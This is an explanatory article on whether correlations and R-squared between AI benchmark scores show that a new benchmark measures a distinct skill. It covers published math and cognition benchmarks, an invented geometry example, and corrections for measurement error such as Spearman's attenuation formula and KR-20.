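# Correlation Between AI Benchmarks as Evidence of Validity: What R-squared Can and Cannot Show

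## Benchmarks, R-squared and the meaning of validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. To show how a new benchmark relates to an older one, researchers often run the same models on both, plot the two sets of scores against each other and fit a straight line. They then report R-squared (R²), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the points follow the line. Researchers often interpret a moderate R² as evidence that the new benchmark is related to known skills and also measures something the older one does not.

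Each point in such a plot represents one model, not a question or a person. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), an ongoing evaluation of models on newly released mathematics competitions, includes a table with one row per model and one column per competition, which is all the data such a plot needs. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on one contest, AIME, and 88.3% on another, HMMT, so its point is at (95.0, 88.3). Each percentage is an average over thirty problems, and the plot doesn't show results on individual problems. A benchmark with 10,000 questions still gives only twelve points if it is run on twelve models.

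### MATH-500 and AIME

For mathematics, the old test on the horizontal axis has usually been MATH-500 or AIME.

MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems sorted into seven subjects and five difficulty levels. A program marks each answer by comparing the model's final result with the reference answer. The large language models of that year got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted more training data for a project on checking solutions line by line, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set and kept the other 500, picked uniformly at random, for evaluation. These 500 have a similar mix of subjects and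 difficulty levels to the full test set, so they are a fair substitute that takes less compute to run, though nobody designed them as a separate benchmark.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for students who have done very well on earlier contests run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The MAA describes it as a three-hour exam with 15 questions, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. This format makes marking trivial and lucky guesses rare. The MAA sets two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II. AI evaluators generally pool them into one set of 30 problems, as in *AIME 2026*, a ready-made evaluation in a UK government code repository.

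AIME took over as the harder test when the best models scored so well on MATH that it no longer separated them, as OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained. On AIME 2024 they were still far apart, with GPT-4o solving 12% of the problems and the new o1 model 74%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, gave results on both tests for six models. The AIME scores ranged from 9.3% to 79.8%, and the MATH-500 scores only from 74.6% to 97.3%. Many groups then tried to reproduce the DeepSeek model, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tabulated their results largely on the same two tests. By then, an author with a new mathematics benchmark could find published AIME and MATH-500 scores for many models, which probably contributed as much to the two tests' popularity as the quality of their problems.

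The top scores on both tests have since risen close to the maximum. GPT-5 leads Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* at 99.4%, and GPT-5.2 scores 99.0% on its *AIME 2025 Benchmark*. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, where the top score was 98.13% in April 2026, no longer accepts new models.

The MATH and AIME benchmarks are also not fully independent. Hendrycks and colleagues built MATH partly from old AIME problems, which they assigned to its hardest level, so a new test that agrees with both benchmarks has not passed two independent checks.

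### An invented geometry test

In this invented example, twelve models with known AIME scores take a new benchmark of 100 geometry questions. The last two columns of the table come from the regression line, which is explained below the table.

| Model | AIME (%) | Geometry test (%) | Predicted from AIME | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 28 | 31.1 | −3.1 |
| B | 39 | 41 | 35.8 | +5.2 |
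| C | 43 | 26 | 38.5 | −12.5 |
| D | 48 | 55 | 41.9 | +13.1 |
| E | 53 | 37 | 45.3 | −8.3 |
| F | 58 | 58 | 48.6 | +9.4 |
| G | 62 | 41 | 51.4 | −10.4 |
| H | 67 | 69 | 54.7 | +14.3 |
| I | 72 | 52 | 58.1 | −6.1 |
| J | 78 | 75 | 62.2 | +12.8 |
| K | 81 | 51 | 64.2 | −13.2 |
| L | 87 | 67 | 68.2 | −1.2 |

The mean score is 60 on AIME and 50 on the geometry test. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far scores spread around their mean, is 17.6 points on AIME and 15.8 on the geometry test.

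The correlation, r, measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. To get it, take each model's distance from the AIME mean and multiply it by the same model's distance from the geometry mean. A model above average on both tests, or below average on both, gives a positive product; a model above on one and below on the other gives a negative product. Add up the twelve products and divide by the largest total that columns with these spreads could produce:

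r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result always lies between −1 and 1, and here it is 0.75. The same twelve models' MATH-500 scores, which are not in the table, correlate with their geometry test scores at r = 0.60.

The regression line is the straight line that makes the squared vertical misses as small as possible in total. Its slope equals r times the ratio of the two spreads, 15.8 to 17.6, and comes to about 0.68 on the unrounded data. Two models ten points apart on AIME should therefore differ by nearly seven points on the geometry test. A residual is the gap between a model's actual score and the score that the line predicts for it. Models J and K are almost level on AIME, so the line puts them almost level on geometry too, at 62 and 64. J in fact gets 75 and K gets 51. The residuals have an SD of about 10.5 points. (Regression software usually divides by a slightly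 smaller number and would print 11.0.)

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the residual variance to the variance of the original scores, where variance is the square of the SD. The geometry scores have a variance of about 251 and the residuals have a variance of about 110, so R² is 1 − 110/251, or 0.56. With a single predictor, R² always equals the square of the correlation r, which is 0.75 here. For MATH-500, r is 0.60, so R² is 0.36.

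Spearman's correlation, ρ, replaces every score with its rank and then applies the same formula. It depends only on the order of the models, so a curved relationship doesn't lower it as long as the order holds, and a single extreme score cannot dominate it. On the invented data ρ is 0.68, which matches the slope only by coincidence. Model K, which ranks second on AIME and seventh on geometry, accounts for much of the gap between ρ and 1.

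### What "56% of the variance" means

Suppose someone has to guess a model's geometry score knowing only that the model is one of these twelve. The best guess is the mean, 50, and the typical error is the full spread of 15.8 points. If they also know the model's AIME score and use the line, the typical error falls to 10.5 points. That is a 56% reduction in squared error, which is all "56% explained" means. In ordinary points, the error shrinks by only about a third, which is one reason the phrase sounds more impressive than the scatter plot looks.

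The R² of 0.56 describes the relationship between the two sets of scores, not the content of either test. It doesn't mean that 56 of the 100 geometry problems draw on AIME skills and the other 44 on something else, and it isn't a share of a skill. This is easier to see when the regression is reversed. If the geometry scores are used to predict the AIME scores, the slope changes to 0.83 but R² is still 0.56. So if the missing 44% were the part of the geometry test that is new, the same reasoning would imply that 44% of AIME is absent from the geometry test.

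The unexplained 44% of the variance can also have several sources. A model may lie off the regression line because it has a real strength in geometry, because of chance, or because of a quirk in how answers are extracted from its output. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models rather than random error. Low reliability lowers R² whatever the two tests measure.

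Above all, R² describes the set of models used to calculate it. The main results table in *MathArena* also has twelve models, all strong, with AIME 2025 scores between 83.3% and 95.0%. Across these models, AIME and CMIMC, a Carnegie Mellon University contest, have a Pearson correlation of r = 0.54 (R² = 0.29) and a Spearman correlation of ρ = 0.59. Yet *MathArena* reports Spearman correlations above 0.80 among AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, presumably from a wider selection of the more than 50 models it evaluates. The AIME and CMIMC questions are the same in both calculations. An author with only the twelve strong models might have concluded that CMIMC measures something largely separate from AIME.

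### Constructs and the two kinds of evidence

Authors use benchmark scores to make claims about an underlying skill. Psychologists call a skill or property that a test should measure, but that nobody can observe directly, a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care less about a system's score on any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics. A high score on one test may not show this. For example, AIME students work without calculators, so the people who write the problems pick numbers that keep the arithmetic light, and a high AIME score is weak evidence about problems with large, awkward numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to warn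 against borrowing human exams without adjustment.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, explains their account and applies it to language models. A researcher who talks of "geometric skill" should be able to say in advance which tests ought to correlate with a geometry test, and roughly how strongly. If the correlations differ from those predictions, either the test or the theory is wrong, and the correlations alone do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design in machine learning is still immature.

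In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named the two halves of this check. Convergent validity is evidence that a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. Discriminant validity is evidence that it agrees less with tests of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske laid out both kinds in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which also varies the method of testing. Freiesleben states the second condition more strictly, requiring no correlation between a reasoning benchmark and one for a theoretically separate ability such as social intelligence. That would be too strict for related skills, where the correlation only needs to be lower than it is between tests of the same skill. AIME, for example, includes geometry problems, so a good geometry test should correlate with it.

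A claim that the geometry test measures a distinct skill needs evidence of both similarity and difference, because either is easy to get alone. A benchmark that assigns scores by coin toss would show almost no correlation with AIME while measuring nothing, and a set of old AIME problems under a new title would correlate highly with it. The invented test's r of 0.75 with AIME falls between these extremes. With only one geometry test, that single correlation has to serve as evidence of both similarity and difference, and it is weak evidence because almost any middling value could be read the same way.

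A second geometry test, written by another team with its own questions and run on the same twelve models, would help show whether geometry is a separate skill. If the two geometry tests correlate at, say, 0.90 while each correlates with AIME at about 0.75, the models that beat their AIME prediction on one geometry test mostly beat it on the other. Model J's extra 13 points would then seem to reflect a strength in geometry. If the two geometry tests correlate no better with each other than with AIME, the case for a separate skill is weak, and the first team's questions may simply have suited J. The single correlation of 0.75 is compatible with both outcomes, so to claim that a skill is distinct, researchers need at least two tests of that skill and at least one test of the skill it is supposed to differ from.

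Few benchmark papers seem to come near this standard, though the best available count uses a looser one. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that scores reflect the skill being tested. An argument that the tasks resemble real work was enough to count. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena appeared in 35.2% of the articles, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because the coding involved judgement and agreement between two reviewers of the same article was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

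## How benchmark authors argue from a correlation

The argument that a new benchmark measures a distinct skill usually has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The new test correlates with accepted tests, so it measures something relevant.
2. The correlation is well below 1, so the new test also measures something that the accepted tests miss.
3. Therefore the new test measures a distinct skill.

The argument for the invented geometry test would go like this. The test correlates with AIME at 0.75 and with MATH-500 at 0.60, so it measures mathematical ability. AIME accounts for only 56% of the variance in the geometry scores and MATH-500 for only 36%, so the test also measures something else. That something else is skill in geometry, which the older tests neglect.

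Each step depends on an assumption. The first is that the correlation comes from shared mathematical skill, but it could come from a general strength that raises a model's score on almost any test. The second is that the correlation is below 1 because the tests differ in content, but chance alone would also lower it. The last step depends on the most assumptions: that the leftover variance has one main source, that this source is a skill, and that the skill is the one named in the benchmark's title.

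The two premises also compete. A higher correlation makes the first more convincing and the second less so.

### Published examples

Authors use correlations of every size this way. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tests emotional understanding by having models read a short dialogue and rate how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict how groups of people respond to surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces two mathematics tests, one with 100 reasoning questions and one with 150 contest problems from high-school to doctoral level.

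Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three psychological tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In the spatial memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. In the card-sorting test, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

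| Authors | New test | Compared with | Models | r | The authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paech | EQ-Bench | MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 16 | 0.97 | "convincing evidence" that the test reflects broad intelligence |
| Hu and colleagues | SimBench | MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 8 | 0.94 | Simulating people is "rooted in broad, knowledge-intensive reasoning" |
| Wei and colleagues | 150 contest problems | Humanity's Last Exam | up to 13 | 0.92 | Gains in long reasoning "transfer almost linearly to contest performance" |
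| Haznitrama and colleagues | Raven's matrices (images) | ARC-AGI 2, abstract visual puzzles | 6 | 0.87 | The test isolates abstract visual reasoning |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | NeuroCognition, all three tests | Average of 11 general benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | The benchmark is "a robust predictor of general model capability" |
| Hu and colleagues | SimBench | OTIS AIME, an AIME-style contest | 8 | 0.48 | Narrow problem-solving is a poor proxy for simulating people |
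| Haznitrama and colleagues | Spatial memory | A long-context reading test | 10 | 0.43 | The tests have "different demand intensities" |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Card sorting | A task-switching test | 10 | 0.24 | Demand intensity again |
| Paech | EQ-Bench | SECEU, an earlier emotional-understanding test | 9 | 0.22 | EQ-Bench has the better method |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Raven's matrices (images) | Average of 11 general benchmarks | 10 | 0.09 | Standard benchmarks often miss this ability |

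Every figure in the table comes from 16 models or fewer, so each has a wide margin of error. The SECEU value is calculated from the scores in Paech's side-by-side comparison of the two tests. His main results list different EQ-Bench scores for five of the nine models, but using those scores instead hardly changes the value.

Paech reported a correlation of 0.97 (an R² of 0.94) between his benchmark of emotional understanding and MMLU, and presented it as a merit. He argued that language models have similar architectures and train on similarly broad data, so emotional and general ability should rise together in models, even though they may vary separately in people. Sixty questions could then stand in for the 14,000 or so in MMLU. That is a reasonable case for using the benchmark as a shorter proxy. But if MMLU already accounts for 94% of the variance, little remains that could reflect emotional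 understanding in particular, so the same correlation would count against a claim that the benchmark measures a distinct skill.

EQ-Bench also agrees far better with a general exam than with SECEU, another test of emotional understanding. This is the reverse of what convergent and discriminant validity require. Paech blamed SECEU, and had some reason to, since SECEU had scored Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, at or above the human average and within 2.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo. But a flaw in SECEU only removes a piece of evidence against EQ-Bench, which still has not been shown to agree with a sound test of the same skill.

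NeuroCognition has a similar problem. Haznitrama and colleagues paired each of their three tests with an outside benchmark that, in their judgement, makes the same mental demand. Two of the three pairs correlate weakly, and with ten models neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21 and p = 0.50). Yet the benchmark as a whole correlates at 0.86 with the general average. One plausible explanation for the weak correlations is that the paired tests differ in how intensely they make the same demand. In card sorting, a model must repeatedly infer a new rule, while the task-switching benchmark tests a switch only once per item. But this explanation could account for almost any shortfall, since nobody had said beforehand how much the difference should lower the correlation.

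The third pair, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI 2, looks much better at 0.87, but much of that depends on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2, while the other five models scored between 5% and 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores correlate at only about 0.65.

The 0.09 between Raven's matrices and the general average has several possible causes besides a distinct ability. Three of the ten models scored between 10% and 13% on the image version, where each question has eight options and guessing gives 12.5%, so their scores are almost no evidence about abstract reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that models often invent visual features that aren't in the picture, which is a failure to read the question. They switched off step-by-step reasoning on this test for two models, which had been using up their output limits.

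The paper's abstract describes NeuroCognition as correlating with standard benchmarks while "still measuring distinct cognitive abilities beyond them". The correlation claim is based on the 0.86 for all three tests together, but the claim about distinct abilities is based in large part on the 0.09 for one version of one test.

Hu and colleagues were more careful. They asked which other abilities go together with predicting people's answers, and they didn't argue from the correlations that SimBench measures a distinct skill. SimBench scores correlated most strongly with MMLU-Pro (0.94), followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.86), a test of instruction following (0.79), ratings from human votes (0.71) and the mathematics contest (0.48). But they interpreted this pattern after seeing it. If the highest and lowest values had been swapped, they could just as easily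 have written that simulating people takes careful step-by-step reasoning more than stored knowledge.

A separate experiment in the same paper supports the paper's interpretation better, because it changes how much a model reasons while leaving its knowledge roughly the same. A correlation across eight different models cannot isolate reasoning in this way. With a budget for extra reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimBench score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 out of 100. A higher reasoning setting raised o4-mini's score only from 27.8 to 29.0. If simulating people depended mainly on long chains of reasoning, more reasoning should have helped.

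*SIMBENCH* and *EQ-Bench* compare a new test with one older test at a time. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a set of six video games for AI models, compares game results with 20 established benchmarks across eight models. It concludes that "every game probes a unique blend of capabilities". One analysis predicts each game's ranking of the models from five groups of benchmarks (language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding). The predictions correlate with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and at 0.25 for the number game 2048. The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because the formula has six adjustable numbers and apparently only eight models to fit.

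The second figure is so low that the prediction more or less failed. The paper still attributes the 2048 ranking mainly to mathematics and coding, although the fitted weight for coding is zero to three decimal places. It treats Super Mario Bros. more cautiously and excludes the game from the rank correlations because the scores vary so much.

### The choice of reference test

R² also depends on which older test an author picks for the horizontal axis. Readers can see this in *SKYLENAGE Technical Report*, which includes each model's scores on several tests.

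Wei and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions from many fields, as their reference. Scores on it account for 76% of the variance in AIME 2025 scores (13 models) but only 24% of the variance in MATH-500 scores (11 models). Wei and colleagues attribute the low figure to a ceiling effect, since all the models score between 85.2% and 99.4% on MATH-500. This is surely a better explanation than the usual argument would give, which is that MATH-500 measures a distinct skill. But if a new benchmark had produced the same R² of 0.24, it would have been easy to present the result as evidence of a distinct skill.

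One paper introduces a 100-question reasoning test without regressing its scores on MATH-500 or AIME, but the published scores are enough to do so. AIME 2025 accounts for about 74% of the variance in the new test (14 models), and MATH-500 for about 9% (12 models). An author who plotted the test only against MATH-500 could therefore report that about 91% of the variance is unexplained, but plotting the same test against AIME would reduce that figure to about 26%.

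Qwen3 has the largest residual in the AIME regression. It scored 79 on the new test, about 11 points more than its AIME score predicts. The difference could come from luck or from a real strength in the puzzle-like reasoning that the test targets. The questions could also resemble Qwen's training material, since Alibaba developed both the model and the benchmark, although Wei and colleagues screened the questions for overlap with existing ones. The R² of 0.74 doesn't show which explanation is right.

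Wei and colleagues wrote that, for the 150 contest problems, long-form reasoning explains 85.1% of the variance between models, and that the other 14.9% is "attributable to factors like subject mix and answer form". Both claims go beyond the data. The 85.1% is the share of variance explained by scores on Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, has an R² of 0.80 with the same exam, so close agreement with it isn't specific to long mathematical derivations. Subject mix and answer form are reasonable guesses for the remainder, but they didn't check whether either one predicts which models lie off the line, and they didn't name random error as a factor.

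### Stating the expected value first

The correlations in the table range from 0.09 to 0.97, and the benchmark authors interpreted almost all of them as support for their benchmark or their account of it. They can cite a high correlation as proof that a benchmark is relevant, a low one as proof that it is novel, and a moderate one as proof of both. But a correlation is evidence for a claim only if some other value could have counted against that claim.

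The remedy is to write down the expected correlation, with reasons, before running the models. Paech came closest. He hypothesized that emotional and general ability would be closely correlated in models, and he listed agreement with established benchmarks among the features he wanted in his benchmark. He didn't say how low a correlation would refute the hypothesis.

The invented geometry test's developers could predict in advance that its correlation with AIME will be between 0.6 and 0.8. They might add that a value above 0.9 would mean AIME already ranks the models about as well, and that a value below 0.4 would make them suspect faulty questions or scoring. The observed 0.75 would then match a prediction that could have failed.

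A correlation in the predicted range would still be weak evidence for a distinct skill, because other explanations imply much the same range. A general mathematics test with careless grading might also correlate with AIME at 0.75. A prediction is more useful when the competing explanations imply different results. For example, benchmark authors could name in advance the models that ought to score above the regression line because their developers trained them heavily on geometry. Careless grading gives no reason to expect those particular models above the line.

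### A fixed threshold of 0.7

Another way to limit after-the-fact interpretation is to use the same cut-off for every benchmark. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) propose that a new benchmark contributes independently only if its highest Spearman's ρ with any existing benchmark is below 0.7. Above 0.7, they write, "marginal information is small", and above 0.9 they regard the new benchmark as redundant.

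Their reason is the amount of repetition they found in existing collections of benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Two of these, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, correlate at ρ = 0.96, so an average over all six counts nearly the same information twice. Sha and Zhao measured the overlap with a quantity they call effective dimensionality:

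ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the scores along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. If six benchmarks were uncorrelated and had equal variances, ED would be 6. If they were all perfectly correlated, one λ would account for all the variance and ED would be 1. The leaderboard's ED is about 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, an instruction-following test with the weakest correlations to the others, changes it by 0.30. A benchmark that correlates weakly with the rest therefore adds more to the collection, at least by this measure.

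The exact cut-off of 0.7 is harder to defend. Sha and Zhao call it a screening heuristic, drawn from the 22 benchmarks they studied. Squaring 0.7 gives 0.49, so in effect a new test passes when no single older test accounts for half the variance in its ranks, but nothing special happens at that point. Among 188 well-known models, GPQA and a reasoning test called MuSR correlate at 0.69, just inside the limit, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.77. A different table in the same paper lists that pair as redundant because it uses another criterion, an interval entirely above 0.5.

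The invented geometry test is a borderline case too. Its Spearman correlation with AIME is 0.68, so it passes, provided that its Spearman correlation with MATH-500 is no higher. It would fail if we used the ordinary correlation, which is 0.75. It would also have failed on the Spearman correlation if model K had answered five more of the 100 questions correctly, because the correlation would have risen to 0.74. Chance could easily produce a difference of five questions.

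A low maximum correlation also doesn't guarantee new information. A benchmark scored by coin tosses would almost always pass, given enough models. So would the average of three older benchmarks that are uncorrelated and have equal spread. The average correlates with each of them at 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is below 0.7, even though the three together predict it perfectly. The rule doesn't detect this because it uses only pairwise correlations.

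Sha and Zhao wrote the rule as a condition that a new benchmark must meet, but meeting it doesn't prove that the benchmark measures a skill. For stronger claims, they recommend further checks, including a comparison with randomly shuffled results.

### What a quick correlation check can catch

Despite these problems, correlating a new benchmark with older ones is worth doing because it takes very little extra work. The older scores are often public, so the authors only have to run their own benchmark, which they would do anyway.

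The check is good at finding redundant tests. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups of models that Sha and Zhao examined, so it doesn't depend on one particular selection of models. Similar checks within a benchmark can show that its categories are less separate than their names suggest. MMLU-Pro sorts its questions into 14 subjects, and the average rank correlation between subjects is 0.95, rising to 0.99 for mathematics and physics. A leaderboard for function calling, in which models have to issue correct commands to other software, has 20 categories, which Sha and Zhao could reduce to seven groups. An author who believes that geometry is separate from the rest of mathematics would benefit from learning early if the models' scores show no sign of it.

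Correlations can also reveal gross failures in a benchmark. If the best models do badly on a new mathematics test and weak ones do well, the most likely causes are a wrong answer key or a program that misreads the answers. Paech began to doubt SECEU after a similarly implausible result, Curie's high score.

So the check is better at rejecting a claim of novelty than at confirming one. A correlation of 0.96 over thousands of models means a new skill can have little effect on the ranking, while a moderate correlation could have many causes besides a new skill. Even a high correlation doesn't rule out a different skill, because, as Sha and Zhao point out, today's models may happen to be good or bad at two different things together, and future models may not be. Removing a redundant test isn't always harmless either. Without MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's top model falls to fourth place and 1,477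 models move by more than 100 ranks, probably in part because the ability MMLU-Pro shares with BBH no longer counts twice.

### Rival explanations of a moderate R²

A moderate R² between a new test and an established one may mean that the new test measures a distinct skill. It may also have other causes:

- Random error: chance moves the scores on both tests, which lowers R² even if the tests measure the same thing.
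- Choice of models: a group of models with similar abilities tends to give a lower R² than a group that runs from weak to strong.
- Score ceilings: when most models score near the maximum on one test, it can no longer separate them.
- Overall model strength: better models do better on almost everything, which can produce a moderate R² between tests of unrelated skills.
- Answer format and prompting: some models lose points because of how a test asks for answers or extracts them.
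- Training exposure: a model may have seen one test's questions, or very similar ones, during training.

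## How much correlation random error removes

A model that takes two AIME papers of equal difficulty will usually get two different scores. One paper may contain more of the problem types it handles well. Language models also generate text partly at random, so a model may fail a question that it would get right on another attempt. Anyone who wants to attribute the unexplained 44% of the variance in the invented example to a distinct skill first needs to know how much of it this random error would produce.

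### Spearman's attenuation formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to work this out. He treated each observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average that a test-taker would get over many equivalent versions of the test:

x = T + e and y = U + f

The errors e and f are pure chance, so they don't correlate with the true scores or with each other. The covariance is the sum of products in the formula for r, divided by the number of models. Chance errors don't change it on average, so cov(x, y) = cov(T, U). But they increase the variance of each set of scores, since var(x) = var(T) + var(e). This makes the denominator of r larger, so the correlation falls.

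In these terms, reliability is var(T)/var(x), so the SD of the true scores equals the SD of the observed scores times the square root of the reliability. Substituting this for both tests gives Spearman's formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

For R², the square roots disappear: the observed R² is the true R² multiplied by both reliabilities.

G. Udny Yule gave a similar derivation in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* and pointed out that more observations don't remove the gap. Testing a thousand models instead of twelve would measure the lowered correlation more precisely, but the correlation would still be too low.

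### Applying it to the geometry test

AIME has 30 questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. Suppose the twelve invented models' true AIME scores have an SD of 15 points. The true variance is then 225 and the error variance about 83, for a total of 308. That matches the observed SD of 17.6, and the reliability is 225/308, or 0.73.

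The geometry test has 100 questions, so its standard error is 5 points. With the same true spread, its reliability is 225/250, or 0.90.

If the two tests measured the same skill, the true R² would be 1 and the observed R² would be about 0.73 × 0.90, or 0.66. Random error alone would therefore leave 34% of the variance unexplained. The actual observed R² is 0.56, only 0.10 lower. Dividing 0.56 by 0.66 gives a true R² of about 0.86, or a correlation of 0.93. On these assumptions, random error accounts for most of the 44% of variance that seems new.

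The result is sensitive to the assumed error, though. A 50% score gives the largest possible standard error, and most of the twelve models are some way from 50% on AIME. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives a reliability formula that uses a separate standard error for each score. It subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance, then divides by the observed variance. This raises the reliabilities to 0.77 and 0.91 and lowers the estimated true shared variance from 0.86 to 0.80.

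### Shared questions and KR-20

Both calculations probably still overstate the error. They use the binomial formula, which treats every question as a fresh draw from a large pool, so part of the error it counts is the luck of getting an easy or hard set. But all twelve models answer the same 30 questions, so a hard set lowers all their scores together, which has little effect on the correlation.

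A model with a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half averages 50%, but its standard error over repeated attempts at these questions is 5.5 points, not 9.1. Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) models each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Plain accuracy gives every question the same weight.

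A better estimate of reliability comes from the Kuder–Richardson formula 20, or KR-20:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σpq / σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, p is the share of models that get a given question right, q is 1 − p, and σ² is the variance of the models' total correct answers. If success on each question were unrelated to success on the others, the variance of the totals would be about Σpq and KR-20 would be close to zero. Any variance beyond that comes from models that do consistently better or worse across questions. Because p is calculated separately for each question, shared difficulty no longer counts as error.

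Suppose the invented models average 95% on ten of the AIME questions, 65% on another ten and 20% on the last ten. Σpq is then 4.35. The variance of the totals is 27.8, so KR-20 is 0.87. A similar mix on the geometry test (85%, 50% and 15%) gives a KR-20 of 0.94.

| How the error is estimated | AIME reliability | Geometry reliability | R² if both tests measured one skill | True shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
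| Binomial, every model at 50% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Binomial, each model at its own score | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| KR-20, questions of mixed difficulty | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

So the proportion of true variance that the geometry test doesn't share with AIME could be 14% or 32%, depending on how unequal the questions are. Determining which requires each model's result on each question. Authors have these results for their own benchmark, but a leaderboard that gives only overall percentages doesn't supply them for the older test.

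KR-20 is Cronbach's alpha for questions marked right or wrong. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, points out that for a fixed number of questions, alpha depends entirely on the average correlation between them. Thirty questions with an average correlation of only 0.08 have a reliability of 0.73, and 100 questions with the same average correlation have a reliability of 0.90. Pooling two years of AIME papers would give 60 questions and a reliability of 0.84.

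A high KR-20 doesn't show what the questions measure. If strong models beat weak ones on every question for reasons unrelated to geometry, KR-20 will still be high. KR-20 is also estimated from only twelve models here, so a value of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.96.

### Repeated runs and new questions

Many evaluators reduce random error by running a model several times and averaging the scores. How much this helps depends on where the error comes from.

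Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the variation between runs directly in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine models 20 times each on the same questions, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a model's random choices. They put the standard deviation (SD) across seeds at 5 to 15 points, but their main results, from ten seeds per model, suggest somewhat less. On AIME 2024, models that score above 25% have SDs of about 3 to 9 points, all below what the binomial formula gives for their scores. For example, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.3% with an SD of 6.3 points, while the formula gives 9.1. On the much longer MATH-500, most SDs are below 2 points.

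They recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME. If one run has an SD of 5 points, the average of ten has an SD of about 1.6. But the same model's AIME score still differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters after averaging over seeds. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with a second. Copying old AIME scores from several papers adds this variation to the horizontal axis of the plot.

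Averaging more runs also can't remove the error that comes from which questions were on the test. A model that is unusually good at counting problems will score higher than its general skill warrants on every run of a test with many of them. In the invented example, a KR-20 of 0.87 implies an error variance of about 39 on AIME. If variation between runs accounts for 25 of that (an SD of 5 points), the choice of questions accounts for the other 14. Averaging ten runs would cut the 25 to 2.5 and leave the 14 unchanged.

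Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer every question four times. To calculate confidence intervals for *MathArena*, they treated the 120 answers on AIME as independent trials, which gives GPT-5 a score of 95.0% plus or minus 3.9 points. But those answers cover only 30 questions. If GPT-5 always failed the same questions, there would be only 30 independent results and the margin would be 7.8 points. The narrower margin is reasonable, and perhaps even too wide, for GPT-5's performance on those 30 questions, but it is too narrow for predicting its score on a new exam.

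They also checked their method by collecting 100 solutions per HMMT problem from each of four models and calculating 25 scores for each model, with four runs per score. Each model's scores were close together, which shows that four runs are enough to control the noise between runs. All 25 scores came from the same thirty problems, so the check couldn't detect luck in the choice of problems.

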